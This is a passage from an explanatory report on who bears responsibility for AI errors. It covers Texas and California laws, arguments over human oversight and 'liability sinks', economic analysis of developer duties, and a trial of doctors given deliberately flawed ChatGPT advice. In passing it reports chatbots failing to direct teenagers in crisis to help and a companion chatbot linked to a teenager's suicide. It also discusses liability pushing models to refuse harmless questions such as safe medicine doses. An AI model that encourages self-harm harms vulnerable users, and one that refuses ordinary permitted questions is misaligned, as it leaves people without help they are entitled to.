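Texas gives the job of checking to the doctor, nurse or other practitioner who uses the AI. Since 1 September 2025, practitioners may use AI for diagnosis if they tell their patients and review all records the AI creates. An earlier version of the bill, described in the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, required practitioners to review the records to ensure that the data was "accurate and properly managed". A House amendment removed that wording. The final text, *S.B. No. 1188*, requires a review "consistent with medical records standards developed by the Texas Medical Board".

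Those standards mostly cover what a record contains. The March 2025 version of *Section 163.1* on Justia requires a complete, legible account made at the time of the visit, and lists items such as the diagnosis and the plan for care. It does not mention AI. It requires accuracy where software has already filled in parts of the examination findings, but has no comparable requirement for a diagnosis that software suggested.

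The amendment is fairer to practitioners, who can follow a records standard but often cannot guarantee that an AI diagnosis is right, though it is worse for patients because a properly kept record can still contain a wrong diagnosis. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the sponsor did not want AI to replace the doctor's role in medical records. A practitioner who carelessly breaks the rule faces a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, and a regulator can suspend or revoke a licence after three violations.

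### Removing a defence

California's Assembly Bill 316 applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The bill does not require a human reviewer. It became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and has been in force since 1 January 2026.

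The law therefore binds developers as well as users. If a woman in California receives the falsely low risk score described earlier and sues the developer, the hospital and her doctor, none of them can defend themselves by saying the software acted on its own. She still has to prove her case against each one, for example by showing that the developer tested the software carelessly.

Assemblymember Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, argued that companies benefiting from AI should be responsible for the harm it does, and that this would encourage them to vet products before using them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant is known to have won with the defence the bill removes, although an airline had tried something like it before a Canadian tribunal. If the defence would have failed anyway, the law changes little in court. However, the Office of Senate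 Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) repeats another committee's warning that removing the defence could encourage people to sue who otherwise would not.

The bill leaves the grounds for liability unchanged, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *AB 316* (2025). The committee was responding to TechNet, an industry group, which overstated the bill's effect when it said the bill risked making companies strictly liable for any harm associated with AI. Legislators also amended the bill in September 2025 to confirm that defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

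The amendment blurs the law's effect. The Assembly committee's analysis had described the bill as a way to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably. The final text bars developers from arguing that the system acted on its own, but still lets them argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. For software that is hard to predict, these arguments are nearly the same, and courts will have to distinguish between them.

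The developer can still argue that the doctor should have caught the error. AB 316 stops defendants from shifting responsibility to the machine, but not to the person who used it, and it leaves courts to decide how far that argument succeeds. Strict product liability is a separate basis for a claim.

### Does a human reviewer make a bad tool look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher on government uses of algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input.

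According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. This evidence comes from experiments, which a later section examines. Green then argues that the policies make faulty tools more acceptable, because a government can answer any objection by pointing to the human in charge. If the tool fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame that human.

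In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected that the judge who sentenced him had seen a computer-generated score for his risk of reoffending. The developer kept the scoring method secret. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores if they received written warnings about the limitations and did not treat the score as decisive. The court accepted the scores partly because judges kept their discretion, although a judge had no way to find out whether a particular score was wrong.

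Green proposes that agencies be required to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. The public would then review this justification before the agency could go ahead.

One reply is that oversight can work if institutions plan for overseers who are incompetent or have bad incentives. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), proposes safeguards such as making overseers justify what they do and having several people decide together. The AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match is a small example. Two reviewers who both lack the relevant information can still make the same mistake, so these safeguards work better against carelessness than against opacity.

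Another defence of human review is that it gives people a way to contest decisions. A patient who believes her insurer is wrong needs somebody with the power to change the decision. She can tell the reviewer where to look and supply facts the software never had. Checking one contested case with her help is much easier than finding the few bad decisions among thousands. Green's evidence about routine oversight does less to undermine this kind of review. The GDPR's right to human intervention and California's telephone number both support it, but they don't help a person who never realises that the decision was wrong.

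It is harder to know whether oversight policies cause governments to adopt tools they would otherwise reject. Green shows how a policy can serve as a justification for adopting a tool, but without the policy, a government might have automated the decision completely. In that case, even a weak reviewer could be an improvement, as long as nobody treats the reviewer's presence as proof that the tool is safe.

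None of these replies undermines Green's demand for evidence, which could also apply to private companies. An insurer, for example, would have to show that its clinicians catch the software's wrong denials before relying on them to do so. The tests would be expensive, especially for small deployers. A developer could run some of them once for all its customers, but each insurer's staff, caseload and deadlines would still affect how many errors its reviewers caught.

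## The case that responsibility requires the ability to check

Many of the rules described so far hold a person responsible for an AI system's mistake even if she could not have detected it. Critics say this is unfair to her. Some add that it is also bad for the people the mistake hurts, because a court may accept her excuse and leave them without compensation.

### Knowledge and control

Most philosophers think a person deserves blame for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second condition with an example in which John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him, unless his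 mistake was his own fault.

A doctor who follows a falsely low risk score is in a similar position. She knows that the software sometimes errs and that an error can lead to a missed cancer, but she doesn't know that this score is wrong. Knowing the general risk isn't enough to make her blameworthy. Doctors prescribe drugs that they know will seriously harm a few patients, and people don't blame them if the drug was the best treatment available.

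Some philosophers, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, treat knowledge as part of control, and others deny that it is a separate condition for responsibility. The dispute matters little here, because a doctor who cannot tell good scores from bad ones also cannot control which kind she follows.

### The responsibility gap

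Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applied these conditions to machines that learn. Ordinarily, he argued, a manufacturer hands over control by telling the operator what the machine will do. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A manufacturer cannot reliably predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning after sale. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody told the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would learn. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible, and called this the responsibility gap.

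That argument doesn't cover software that stays the same after it is sold, but another part of the paper does. Matthias thought people could not supervise a machine that had more information than they did or worked too fast for them. He discussed software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. It is intended for places without an experienced pathologist, so no expert is there to confirm each diagnosis, and a place that had one would not need the software.

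Matthias went too far in treating this as a gap in nearly every kind of responsibility. He mostly discussed moral and legal responsibility together, and he dismissed statistics about a machine's performance because they cannot rule out individual errors. But a manufacturer that knows how often its software misses a cancer can decide whether the software is good enough to sell, and can answer for that decision. Matthias himself conceded that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, which is a similar point.

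A smaller gap remains, because there may be nobody to blame for a particular error if everyone chose and tested the tool properly. This also happens without learning machines. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost.

### The moral crumple zone

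People may still look for someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over a system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the aircraft switched to a mode in which its computer no longer prevented the pilots from stalling it. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The wings soon met the air at such a steep angle that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose,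 the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. Neither pilot could feel through his own controls what the other was doing.

French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback among the causes, as well as the crew's training, communication and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots and gave less attention to the fact that Airbus already knew about icing in these sensors and had started to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after that could only count as human. Green criticises the same pattern in government use of algorithms, where the official in charge can take the blame for a faulty tool.

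The pilots are an imperfect example of people who could not check. Elish thinks they had enough information to recover, although the aircraft's design and their lack of practice at manual flying made recovery much harder. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, is a closer match for an opaque risk score. A software fault made it deliver radiation while displaying a message that it had not, so technicians gave patients further doses. The technicians could tell that something was wrong only from patients who felt pain.

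Yet Elish uses the Therac-25 as a counterexample, because the blame went to the manufacturer. She attributes this partly to timing, since a months-long inquiry had identified the fault before the press reported the accidents. The case suggests that users who plainly could not have detected an error may escape blame if somebody investigates first. Users who appear to have had a chance to detect it, such as a doctor who signed a report after a rushed review, are more at risk of blame.

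### Errors that more care would not prevent

Courts could make the opposite mistake and hold nobody liable. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, starts from the rule that nobody is negligent for failing to do the impossible. The test is whether a reasonable person could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Selbst distinguishes AI that copies a human ability from AI meant to exceed one. Anyone watching can see the mistake when a car's software fails to recognise a bus, but a doctor has no principled way to decide whether to believe medical software that suggests a rare diagnosis she had missed.

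The harm is foreseeable in the usual legal sense, because everyone knows that a misdiagnosis can injure a patient. But the doctor cannot foresee whether a particular output is wrong, so taking more care would not help her. She can exercise care only earlier, when deciding whether to use the tool. If that decision was reasonable, Selbst argues, a court cannot later call her unreasonable for missing an error that no human could detect. The court must hold her liable for all such errors or for none, and he thinks courts are unlikely to choose the first.

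Suppose doctors at a hospital miss 20 cancers a year, 12 of them through carelessness. Twelve patients can recover damages and eight cannot. The hospital then adopts software that reduces the misses to ten, none of which a careful doctor could have caught. Half as many patients are harmed, but ten now go without compensation instead of eight. Selbst's main worry is that software can be a clear improvement and still take away the legal claims of the people it fails.

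Selbst allows for some exceptions. A doctor can recognise the mistake described earlier if the software shows that it treats asthma as a sign of lower risk from pneumonia. If it instead linked pneumonia to skin cancer, she could see the link but not know whether to trust it. Experience also helps. Clinicians at Duke's hospitals in North Carolina developed new skills in working with software that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and courts might come to expect such skills of everyone. But he thinks some errors would remain undetectable.

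The law has a similar difficulty with errors that people could catch but usually don't. Software that warns of dangerous drug combinations often produces so many alerts that doctors start ignoring them. A court could require extraordinary attention from doctors, but then fewer of them would use the software. If it instead accepted the attention an average doctor manages, more injured patients would go uncompensated.

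Selbst was writing about the people who use AI, and his reasoning is weaker as an excuse for developers. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that it misplaces responsibility to excuse developers of autonomous agents on the grounds that nobody could have predicted the complicated route by which an agent injured someone. The two positions are compatible, because a developer can test its system on thousands of cases before release and the doctor cannot.

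### Doctors as "liability sinks"

In Britain, writers on medical AI have tended to worry that clinicians will be held liable for a system's mistakes. The usual term for someone who absorbs this liability is "liability sink", as in the title of Lawton, Morgan and Porter's *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, argue that negligence law in England and Wales is likely to make clinicians solely liable for harm from software defects, even though the software contributed to the decision.

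Smith and Ives (2026), in *If clinicians could be held liable for AI errors*, warn that a clinician could even face criminal responsibility because she chose to follow the AI's recommendation. They think this could be unfair because the developer built the system to influence her decision, and her employer may have told her to use it.

This conflicts with Selbst's prediction that injured patients will regularly lose. Each side is probably right about different errors. A clinician does not breach her duty by missing an error that no competent colleague could have spotted. If she might have noticed something odd, she is an easy target for a lawsuit, especially when the patient has no practical claim against the developer. In the National Health Service (NHS), the employer normally pays the damages, so an employed doctor may worry more about her licence.

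Rejecting the AI's recommendation does not protect her either. Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that supports doctors and dentists, has called for law reform. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the organisation says clinicians risk an allegation of negligence if they reject an appropriate recommendation, and risk becoming the liability sink if they follow an inappropriate one. The organisation has an interest in reducing claims against its members, but its description is fair.

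### The Professional Standards Authority's workshop

The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health and care regulators, commissioned a workshop on these problems with the University of Bristol. At the workshop, held online on 27 February 2026, 17 service users, 16 people from regulators and five others discussed five invented scenarios (Smith, Ives and colleagues 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

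In one case, software flags a tumour on a CT scan, but the area looks entirely clear to Lewis, the radiographer. The software cannot explain why it flagged the scan, but it may detect changes before a human can. Hospital policy allows staff to follow the software's finding, and the patient wants treatment. The group discussing the case thought Lewis was unlikely to be responsible for any harm unless he had ignored guidance or the usual process for shared decisions. They assigned more responsibility to the hospital, and perhaps the most to the developer.

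Participants were stricter about a social worker whose transcription tool wrongly recorded that a client, Kai, had suicidal thoughts. Pressed for time, the social worker scanned the text for a couple of minutes and filed it, which led to an unnecessary and distressing mental health assessment. Participants did not see the duty to check as new, since professionals who dictate notes for someone else to type have always had to check them. But they thought that, because of system pressures, a sanction might not be appropriate even when the professional was responsible.

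These responses differ according to whether the person could check the output. The social worker was there when Kai spoke and could have corrected the record, while Lewis could not see whatever the software had found.

Smith and colleagues describe a "perfect storm" in which an employer requires or encourages professionals to use AI, they lack the power to challenge it, and they keep all the responsibility. The workshop's main suggestions for avoiding this were:

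- regulators should not place sole responsibility on frontline staff for risks that arise from the wider system
- AI should meet suitable safety standards before anyone deploys it
- employers should allow enough time for checking
- professionals should receive training throughout their careers
- staff and patients should have clear ways to report problems.

The report also describes a duty that a professional could fulfil. She might have to confirm that the tool is approved for the intended use, follow the guidance, consider whether the output looks plausible, and report errors. Lewis could do all of this without knowing whether the tumour was real.

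The report presents these suggestions as a starting point for further research, not as recommendations. Professionals who use AI did not take part, because the organisers wanted to avoid duplicating separate events for them. The workshop is therefore useful evidence of what some regulators and patients consider fair, but it shows little about what clinicians can check in practice.

### A law that excuses the user

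The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 reflects part of the argument. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", someone who could take control of a self-driving car but is not driving it. The user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. If it runs a red light, the company responsible for its self-driving system may face regulatory penalties instead. The user-in-charge must still take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

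The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had proposed this immunity in 2022. They relied on research showing that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to carry it out. Elish's study includes a well-known example from 2018, when a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Public attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down and, according to Selbst, later faced a criminal charge.

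The Act would not have helped that driver. It covers only cars that the government has authorised as able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. If a car still needs monitoring, the person at the wheel counts as its driver and remains responsible, however bad people are at monitoring.

The comparison between self-driving cars and AI advice fails in several ways. A driver may have a second to react, whereas someone reading advice usually has minutes or days, and nothing happens until she acts on it. A doctor also cannot tell that a risk score is wrong just by paying attention, the way a driver can see a pedestrian. Regulators can compare a car with a careful, competent human driver, but there is no single standard for a general chatbot's answers, which cover law, medicine and much else, and no equivalent authorisation. An AI agent that sends emails or moves money by itself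 is more like the car, since it can do damage before anyone reads its output.

### Choosing to rely, and who pays

Defenders of user responsibility can reply with an idea from the philosophy of blame. John's ignorance does not excuse him if he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. Philosophers call an act that causes a person's own later ignorance a "benighting act". A doctor commits one if she starts using software without reading the list of its limits. She controlled that choice, so she can be to blame for it even if she could not have caught the error that followed.

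Some philosophers would excuse her unless she realised at the time that skipping the list was wrong. Others object, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this kind of view would let people avoid blame by not thinking about what they are doing. Negligence law is consistent with the objection, because its standard is what a reasonable person would have done. But the reply applies only where there was an earlier fault, so it does not cover a doctor who studied the evidence and made a sensible choice, or a trainee whose employer chose for her.

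Lewis could also remain answerable without being liable. Fotheringham and Smith propose that professionals receive detailed guidance and that the law consider pooling the risk, so that the cost of a claim would not fall on one clinician. A patient could then receive compensation without having to prove that Lewis should have seen the error, and Lewis would still have to answer to his regulator.

Selbst worries most about the objection that victims may have nobody to sue. He does not want users to escape their duties "by buying a fancier computer", and would prefer laws that require AI to be interpretable and transparent, or another way of compensating the injured. In the United Kingdom, because of the limits on developers' liability described earlier, some patients would have nobody to sue if courts excused doctors before those limits were changed. Parliament avoided this problem for self-driving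 cars with a 2018 Act, under which the insurer pays people whom the car injures while driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Members of the public, by contrast, are usually the ones harmed when they rely on bad AI advice, so excusing them does not deprive anyone else of compensation. If a tenant follows a chatbot's bad advice about eviction, her inability to check it is a reason for a court not to reduce her damages for carelessness. Whether the developer owes her any damages depends on other arguments, including the economic one about who could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

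## The case for a duty on developers, and its critics

A tenant who gets bad advice from a chatbot sees one conversation, while the developer can look for the same error across millions, change the design, and insure against whatever it fails to fix. Supporters of a duty of care for developers think these advantages matter more than the user's chance to check an answer.

### What supporters propose

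Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by policy analyst Allie Maloney, calls on Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and deployers. They would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to children, test for it and publish the results. Maloney focuses on features the company controls, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations and its human-like manner. She doubts that voluntary promises are enough, because companies have strong incentives to keep children using their products.

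One of Maloney's examples is ChatGPT for Teens. In October 2026, the non-profit Common Sense Media rated it an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. A teenager in crisis would have difficulty noticing this omission, but testers can measure how often it happens by running hundreds of conversations. Maloney thinks OpenAI could probably have caught the problem before release if the law had required it to assess the risk.

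In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) would treat an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it. They argue that a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries written by people it hired, and that excusing it when software writes them would give it a reason to replace those people. Their main example is Google, which both builds and deploys its search summaries. The argument helps less with a letting agency that puts a chatbot it bought from another company on its website. The agency should answer to its customers, but it can't retrain the model, and what the model's developer owes is a separate question.

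In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability in the United States. At present, developers mostly owe no duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm. If a company carelessly releases a sales chatbot that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to impose a duty in two situations, where the model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate legal wrong if a person did it, and where it clearly falls short of what people can expect of a safe product. It is unclear whether this would help a tenant whose chatbot was simply wrong about eviction law.

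He also proposes that if a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, a jury could infer from that behaviour alone that the developer was careless. The user's family would not first have to find out how the company tested its model, which outsiders usually cannot see.

### The cheapest cost avoider

One school of law and economics would place liability on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a steam train that sets fire to crops. If the cheapest precaution is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily, it might make sense to put most of the liability on the farmer. According to Coase's theorem, the choice of who is liable would not affect efficiency if the two could bargain freely, because a railway that was liable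 could pay the farmer to plant clover. A million chatbot users cannot bargain with a developer, so in their case it matters whom the law holds liable.

In an invented example, a system produces a million outputs, 1% of them are wrong, and each uncaught error costs £1,000. If nobody checks the outputs, the errors cost £10 million. Checking an output takes £15 of a user's time and catches half of the errors. A check therefore prevents an average loss of £5, which is less than it costs, so users should not check. The developer could halve the number of errors with a £2 million fix, which would prevent £5 million of losses.

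Now suppose the errors are invented citations, which a user can check for £1 each and always catch. Each check saves £10 on average.

| Precaution | Total cost | Harm prevented | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users make the £15 check | £15 million | £5 million | £10 million loss |
| Developer makes the fix | £2 million | £5 million | £3 million gain |
| Users make the £1 citation check | £1 million | £10 million | £9 million gain |

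The developer should bear the duty for errors that are hard to check, and the user should bear it for citations. The duty for citations would move to the developer if the developer could look them all up automatically for less than £1 million.

A developer that owes nothing has little reason to make the fix, since it would pay the £2 million and others would gain the £5 million. It could charge more for a more accurate product only if customers could tell the difference. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) presents a formal model in which customers cannot observe what a developer spends on accuracy. If the law makes only the user liable, the developer in this model spends nothing.

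A duty of care would change that. Under the Hand formula, which American courts sometimes use, it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, so a developer that skipped the £2 million fix would be careless. Once it had made the fix, it would owe nothing for the remaining 5,000 errors. Strict liability would also lead it to make the fix, but it would still have to pay for those errors.

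The result depends on the cost of verification, so it can differ between outputs of the same system, such as a citation and a summary, and between users, such as a lawyer and a tenant. It also depends on the stakes. If each error cost £5,000, the £15 check would save £25 and be worth making. In its consumer terms, OpenAI tells users to evaluate outputs but makes none of these distinctions. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, also reject a uniform rule and would vary liability with the application and the type of harm.

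Segal (2026) argues in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* that AI has made the cheapest-cost-avoider test misleading. The doctor or loan officer closest to the injury often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no real control over the risks. He would put liability on whoever is best placed to observe and manage those risks across the whole system. His diagnosis is right, but the test can accommodate it, because a doctor who cannot detect an error is not the cheapest cost avoider, however close she is to the patient.

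Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, adds that liability is useful only if it changes someone's behaviour. He thinks it will not make consumers more careful, because they misjudge risks and their health insurers don't charge them more for using risky AI products. For physical injuries, he would make manufacturers and deployers pay regardless of fault. He rejects this for financial and legal advice because investments can fall in value together even when the advice is sound, and no adviser can insure against that. This reason applies better to investments than to evictions, because one tenant's missed deadline does not usually cause another's. However, a model that gets the deadline wrong for one tenant may get it wrong for thousands.

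### Uses the developer did not foresee

Unlike a company that makes software for reading mammograms, the developer of a general-purpose model does not know what its customers will use it for. Ramakrishnan supports negligence liability but takes this difficulty seriously. He imagines a university that carelessly adapts a model for diagnosing rare diseases, causing a patient to be misdiagnosed. The university may be liable, but he thinks the original developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that a broker, which has a compliance team, is far more likely than the model's developer to be good at preventing breaches of securities law.

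Negligence law requires precautions only against risks that a reasonable developer would foresee, which answers much of this objection. For example, OpenAI offers a service called ChatGPT Health, so it can foresee that people will ask about their symptoms. Developers also learn about risks from experience. *Operational Agency* (2026) would treat a developer as knowing about any risk identified in the system's own logs or risk assessments. If a user deliberately got around reasonable safeguards, the developer could often escape liability.

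The LessWrong essay explains why mistakes and malice call for different rules. When the harm comes from mistakes, a single design change can save every user from having to be constantly careful. Malicious users, however, can adapt to whatever the developer does, and they could easily avoid the harm by not intending it.

But if developers are liable for what their own records show, they have a reason not to look for risks. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover the risks of their models. He concludes that liability is not enough, and that government bodies or independent experts must make sure developers investigate before anyone is hurt. Maloney's proposal for compulsory tests with published results would require some of this investigation to protect children. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the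 Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes another approach, in which developers receive immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. That would encourage openness, but injured people would lose their claims.

### Advice that people would lose

Liability could also make developers withhold useful answers. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a question about the safe dose of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm themselves, the developer would make the model refuse far more often than it should. A parent with a feverish child would get no answer, and parents are much less likely to sue over a refusal than over a wrong dose. He thinks liability has probably already driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their production.

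The invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose the developer earns £4 million from its service and each correct answer is worth £50 to the user. After the £2 million fix, users get nearly £50 million of benefit and suffer £5 million of harm, so the service is worth keeping. Under strict liability, the developer would lose £3 million and might close it. Under a duty of care, the developer would keep £2 million. The developer could raise its prices to cover strict liability, but people who use a free chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer might then lose access to it.

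This is a good reason to prefer a duty of care to strict liability for most advice. Ramakrishnan distinguishes between a chatbot that makes up plainly false medical information and one that suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. He is open to holding the developer liable without proof of fault in the first case, but not the second. He admits that lawsuits are expensive and courts make mistakes, so even a duty of care may make developers too cautious. Judges may therefore need to dismiss weak claims early.

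American courts may reach the same compromise without new laws. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, believes courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges consider AI socially useful. He thinks negligence claims can still push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security.

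Schneier and Sanders accept that liability may make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable, and write, "We're OK with this outcome." They compare AI with human professionals, who would be liable for the same mistakes. The comparison is fair when a hospital replaces its doctors with software, but less convincing for a tenant who could never afford a lawyer, because her alternative to an imperfect chatbot may be no advice at all.

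### Free expression

In the United States, developers have also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, did so when a mother sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, which followed months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, according to *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026). OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in a similar case, and xAI has told a court that every choice in building its chatbot, Grok, is an expressive act.

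The concern behind this defence is reasonable. Holding a developer liable for bad advice means holding it liable for words, and fear of lawsuits may lead it to steer its chatbot away from abortion, drug use and other subjects on which people need frank information. Stanger and Schneier reply that rights belong to humans and not to machines. That does not fully answer Character.AI, which invoked a right belonging to its human users.

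They also point out that OpenAI raises a free speech defence in the same document in which it says it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. Defendants routinely raise several defences at once, so this is less damaging than it sounds.

A stronger answer is that the law already holds people liable for some harmful speech. A doctor who gives dangerously wrong advice, for example, can be liable for malpractice. A duty to test a chatbot, or to make it direct suicidal users to help, also leaves the company free to express any opinion. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the mother's case on free-speech grounds. That was an early ruling, and Ramakrishnan notes that the parties later agreed to settle, so the case leaves the constitutional question open.

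### Small developers and insurance

A large company can spread the cost of testing over millions of users, while a start-up may struggle to pay for it or to find insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that insurers appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when policies come up for renewal. But according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far.

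Liability insurance can also be a wasteful way to compensate people. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many injured people already have health insurance, so developers' liability insurance would cover the same losses again and raise the total cost. His objection is strongest for medical injuries. A tenant, by contrast, is unlikely to have insurance against losing her home because of bad legal advice.

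A duty of care is easier on small developers than critics suggest. In the invented example, a start-up that produced only 10,000 outputs would cause £100,000 of harm. Spending £2 million to halve its errors would prevent only £50,000 of that harm, so the start-up would not be careless to refuse. If it builds on a large company's model, the large company may be able to make the fix once for all its customers.

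Developers that cannot pay damages are a harder case. Maloney reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and that its technology will probably survive under licence. Strict liability also gives a company less reason to be careful about harms large enough to bankrupt it. A company that would lose everything after a £1 billion disaster has no additional financial reason to prevent a £5 billion one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it at least some reason, because it may escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care.

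### Users who stop checking

A duty on developers could make users careless. De Chiara and her colleagues model professionals whose use of AI may harm someone else, such as a patient. If the developer pays for the harm, a professional may follow the AI's recommendation without checking it enough, especially if a mistake would do little damage to her reputation. Making her liable instead gives her the right incentive to check, but it gives the developer no reason to improve the system.

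De Chiara and colleagues find that making the professional liable can produce the better overall result only if it leads her to check. Once the technology is accurate enough, checking is no longer worth the cost, and making the developer liable works better. With their illustrative values, even a liable professional stops checking when the AI's information is reliable more than about 89% of the time. The same pattern appears in the earlier example. If each error costs £5,000, the £15 check saves £25 before the developer's fix but only £12.50 after it, so a user who then stops checking is making a sensible decision.

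Where checking is still worthwhile, the law can divide liability. De Chiara and her colleagues consider a rule under which the professional pays if she did not check and the developer pays if she did. This gives the professional a strong reason to check, but she must be able to prove she did, and she may sometimes check only to avoid liability. The law could also make each pay a share, which gives both some reason to take care.

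Members of the public who take a chatbot's advice already have a reason to be careful, because any harm usually falls on them. In the model, a user who suffers all the harm has the same incentive to check under no liability rule as under one that makes her liable. A "sole risk" clause in a chatbot's terms therefore does not make her more careful, but it does reduce the developer's incentive to improve the system.

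## Whether trained professionals catch AI errors

A duty to check AI outputs protects patients and clients only if the people who have it find the errors. Researchers usually test this by giving professionals AI advice that contains known mistakes and counting how many they miss. Most participants have been doctors, though one large experiment involved recruiters and bank staff.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

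Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o and conventional resources if they wished. Half of the doctors received the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

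Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. Under the trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

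These averages probably understate the effect on the flawed cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, so some doctors in the second group may never have seen an error.

Because every participant in the trial was trained, it cannot support the claim in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a doctor's commentary, that training made no difference. Untrained doctors might have done much worse. But the participants had 20 hours of training, far more than most professionals will get, and a large gap remained. That is a problem for rules that rely on training, such as the EU AI Act's duty on deployers and the RICS standard for surveyors.

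### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

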